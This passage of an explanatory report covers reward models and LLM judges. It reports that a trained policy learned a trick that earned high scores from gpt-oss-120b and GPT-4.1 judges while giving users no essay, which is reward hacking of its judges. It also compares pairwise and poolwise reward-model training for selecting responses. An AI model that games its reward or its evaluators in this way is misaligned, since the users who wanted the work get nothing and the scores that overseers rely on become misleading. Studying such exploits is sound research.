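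The experiment included no human ratings, but people would almost certainly not confirm this gain, because a user who wanted an essay got none. gpt-oss-120b still gave such responses high scores after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. GPT-4.1 also rewarded the trick when it judged the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, where the policy scored 89.6%, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. Both judges date from 2025, and newer ones may be less susceptible to it.

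The difference between the judges probably comes from whether they learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Those that did may also have learned its blind spots, so a policy that fools one of them also fools gpt-oss-120b. The other judges had different weaknesses, and gpt-oss-120b gave low scores to the policies that exploited them. If this explanation is right, the collapse in the first three rows and the rise in the last two both come from policies exploiting their judges, and the gold standard could detect this only in the first three.

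Some of the improvement may have been real. The scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and much faster afterwards, and the quoted example comes from step 1,100. Human ratings of earlier checkpoints would show whether the reasoning judges had improved the policy before it learned the trick.

### Choosing responses across prompts

Developers also use reward models to filter training data, for instance by keeping the highest-scoring 30% of responses across many prompts. Pairwise accuracy is a weak guide here, because it measures only how well a model ranks responses to the same prompt.

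Suppose one prompt has responses of quality 4 and 3, and another has responses of quality 2 and 1. A reward model scores the first two responses as 1 and 0, and the other two as 3 and 2. It orders both pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. But a developer who keeps the two highest-scoring responses of the four ends up with the two worst. Bradley-Terry training doesn't prevent this, because it uses only the gaps between scores for the same prompt.

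*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured the effect with human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. They trained reward models from Qwen3 1.7B in two ways, with five runs of each. Some models learned both the average rating of each prompt's responses and the differences between them, while others learned only the differences. The models that learned only the differences were slightly more accurate within prompts (76.1% against 75.3%). But when each kind was used to select the top 30% of responses to 1,123 new prompts, the responses these models selected had an average rating 0.118 points lower. Their selections were rated lower in all five pairs of runs, and a 0.6B model gave a similar result.

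Published reward models, even those trained only on pairs of responses, hold some useful information about differences between prompts. Six of them, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, selected responses with average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection and 3.73 for the best possible selection. Around 90% of the shortfall from the best came from keeping too many responses to some prompts and too few to others, and about 10% came from misranking responses to the same prompt.

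Many reinforcement learning algorithms subtract each prompt's average score, which discards the differences in average score between prompts. This subtraction left every ranking within a prompt unchanged but lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned language models on data selected with and without the subtraction and found no difference between the models.
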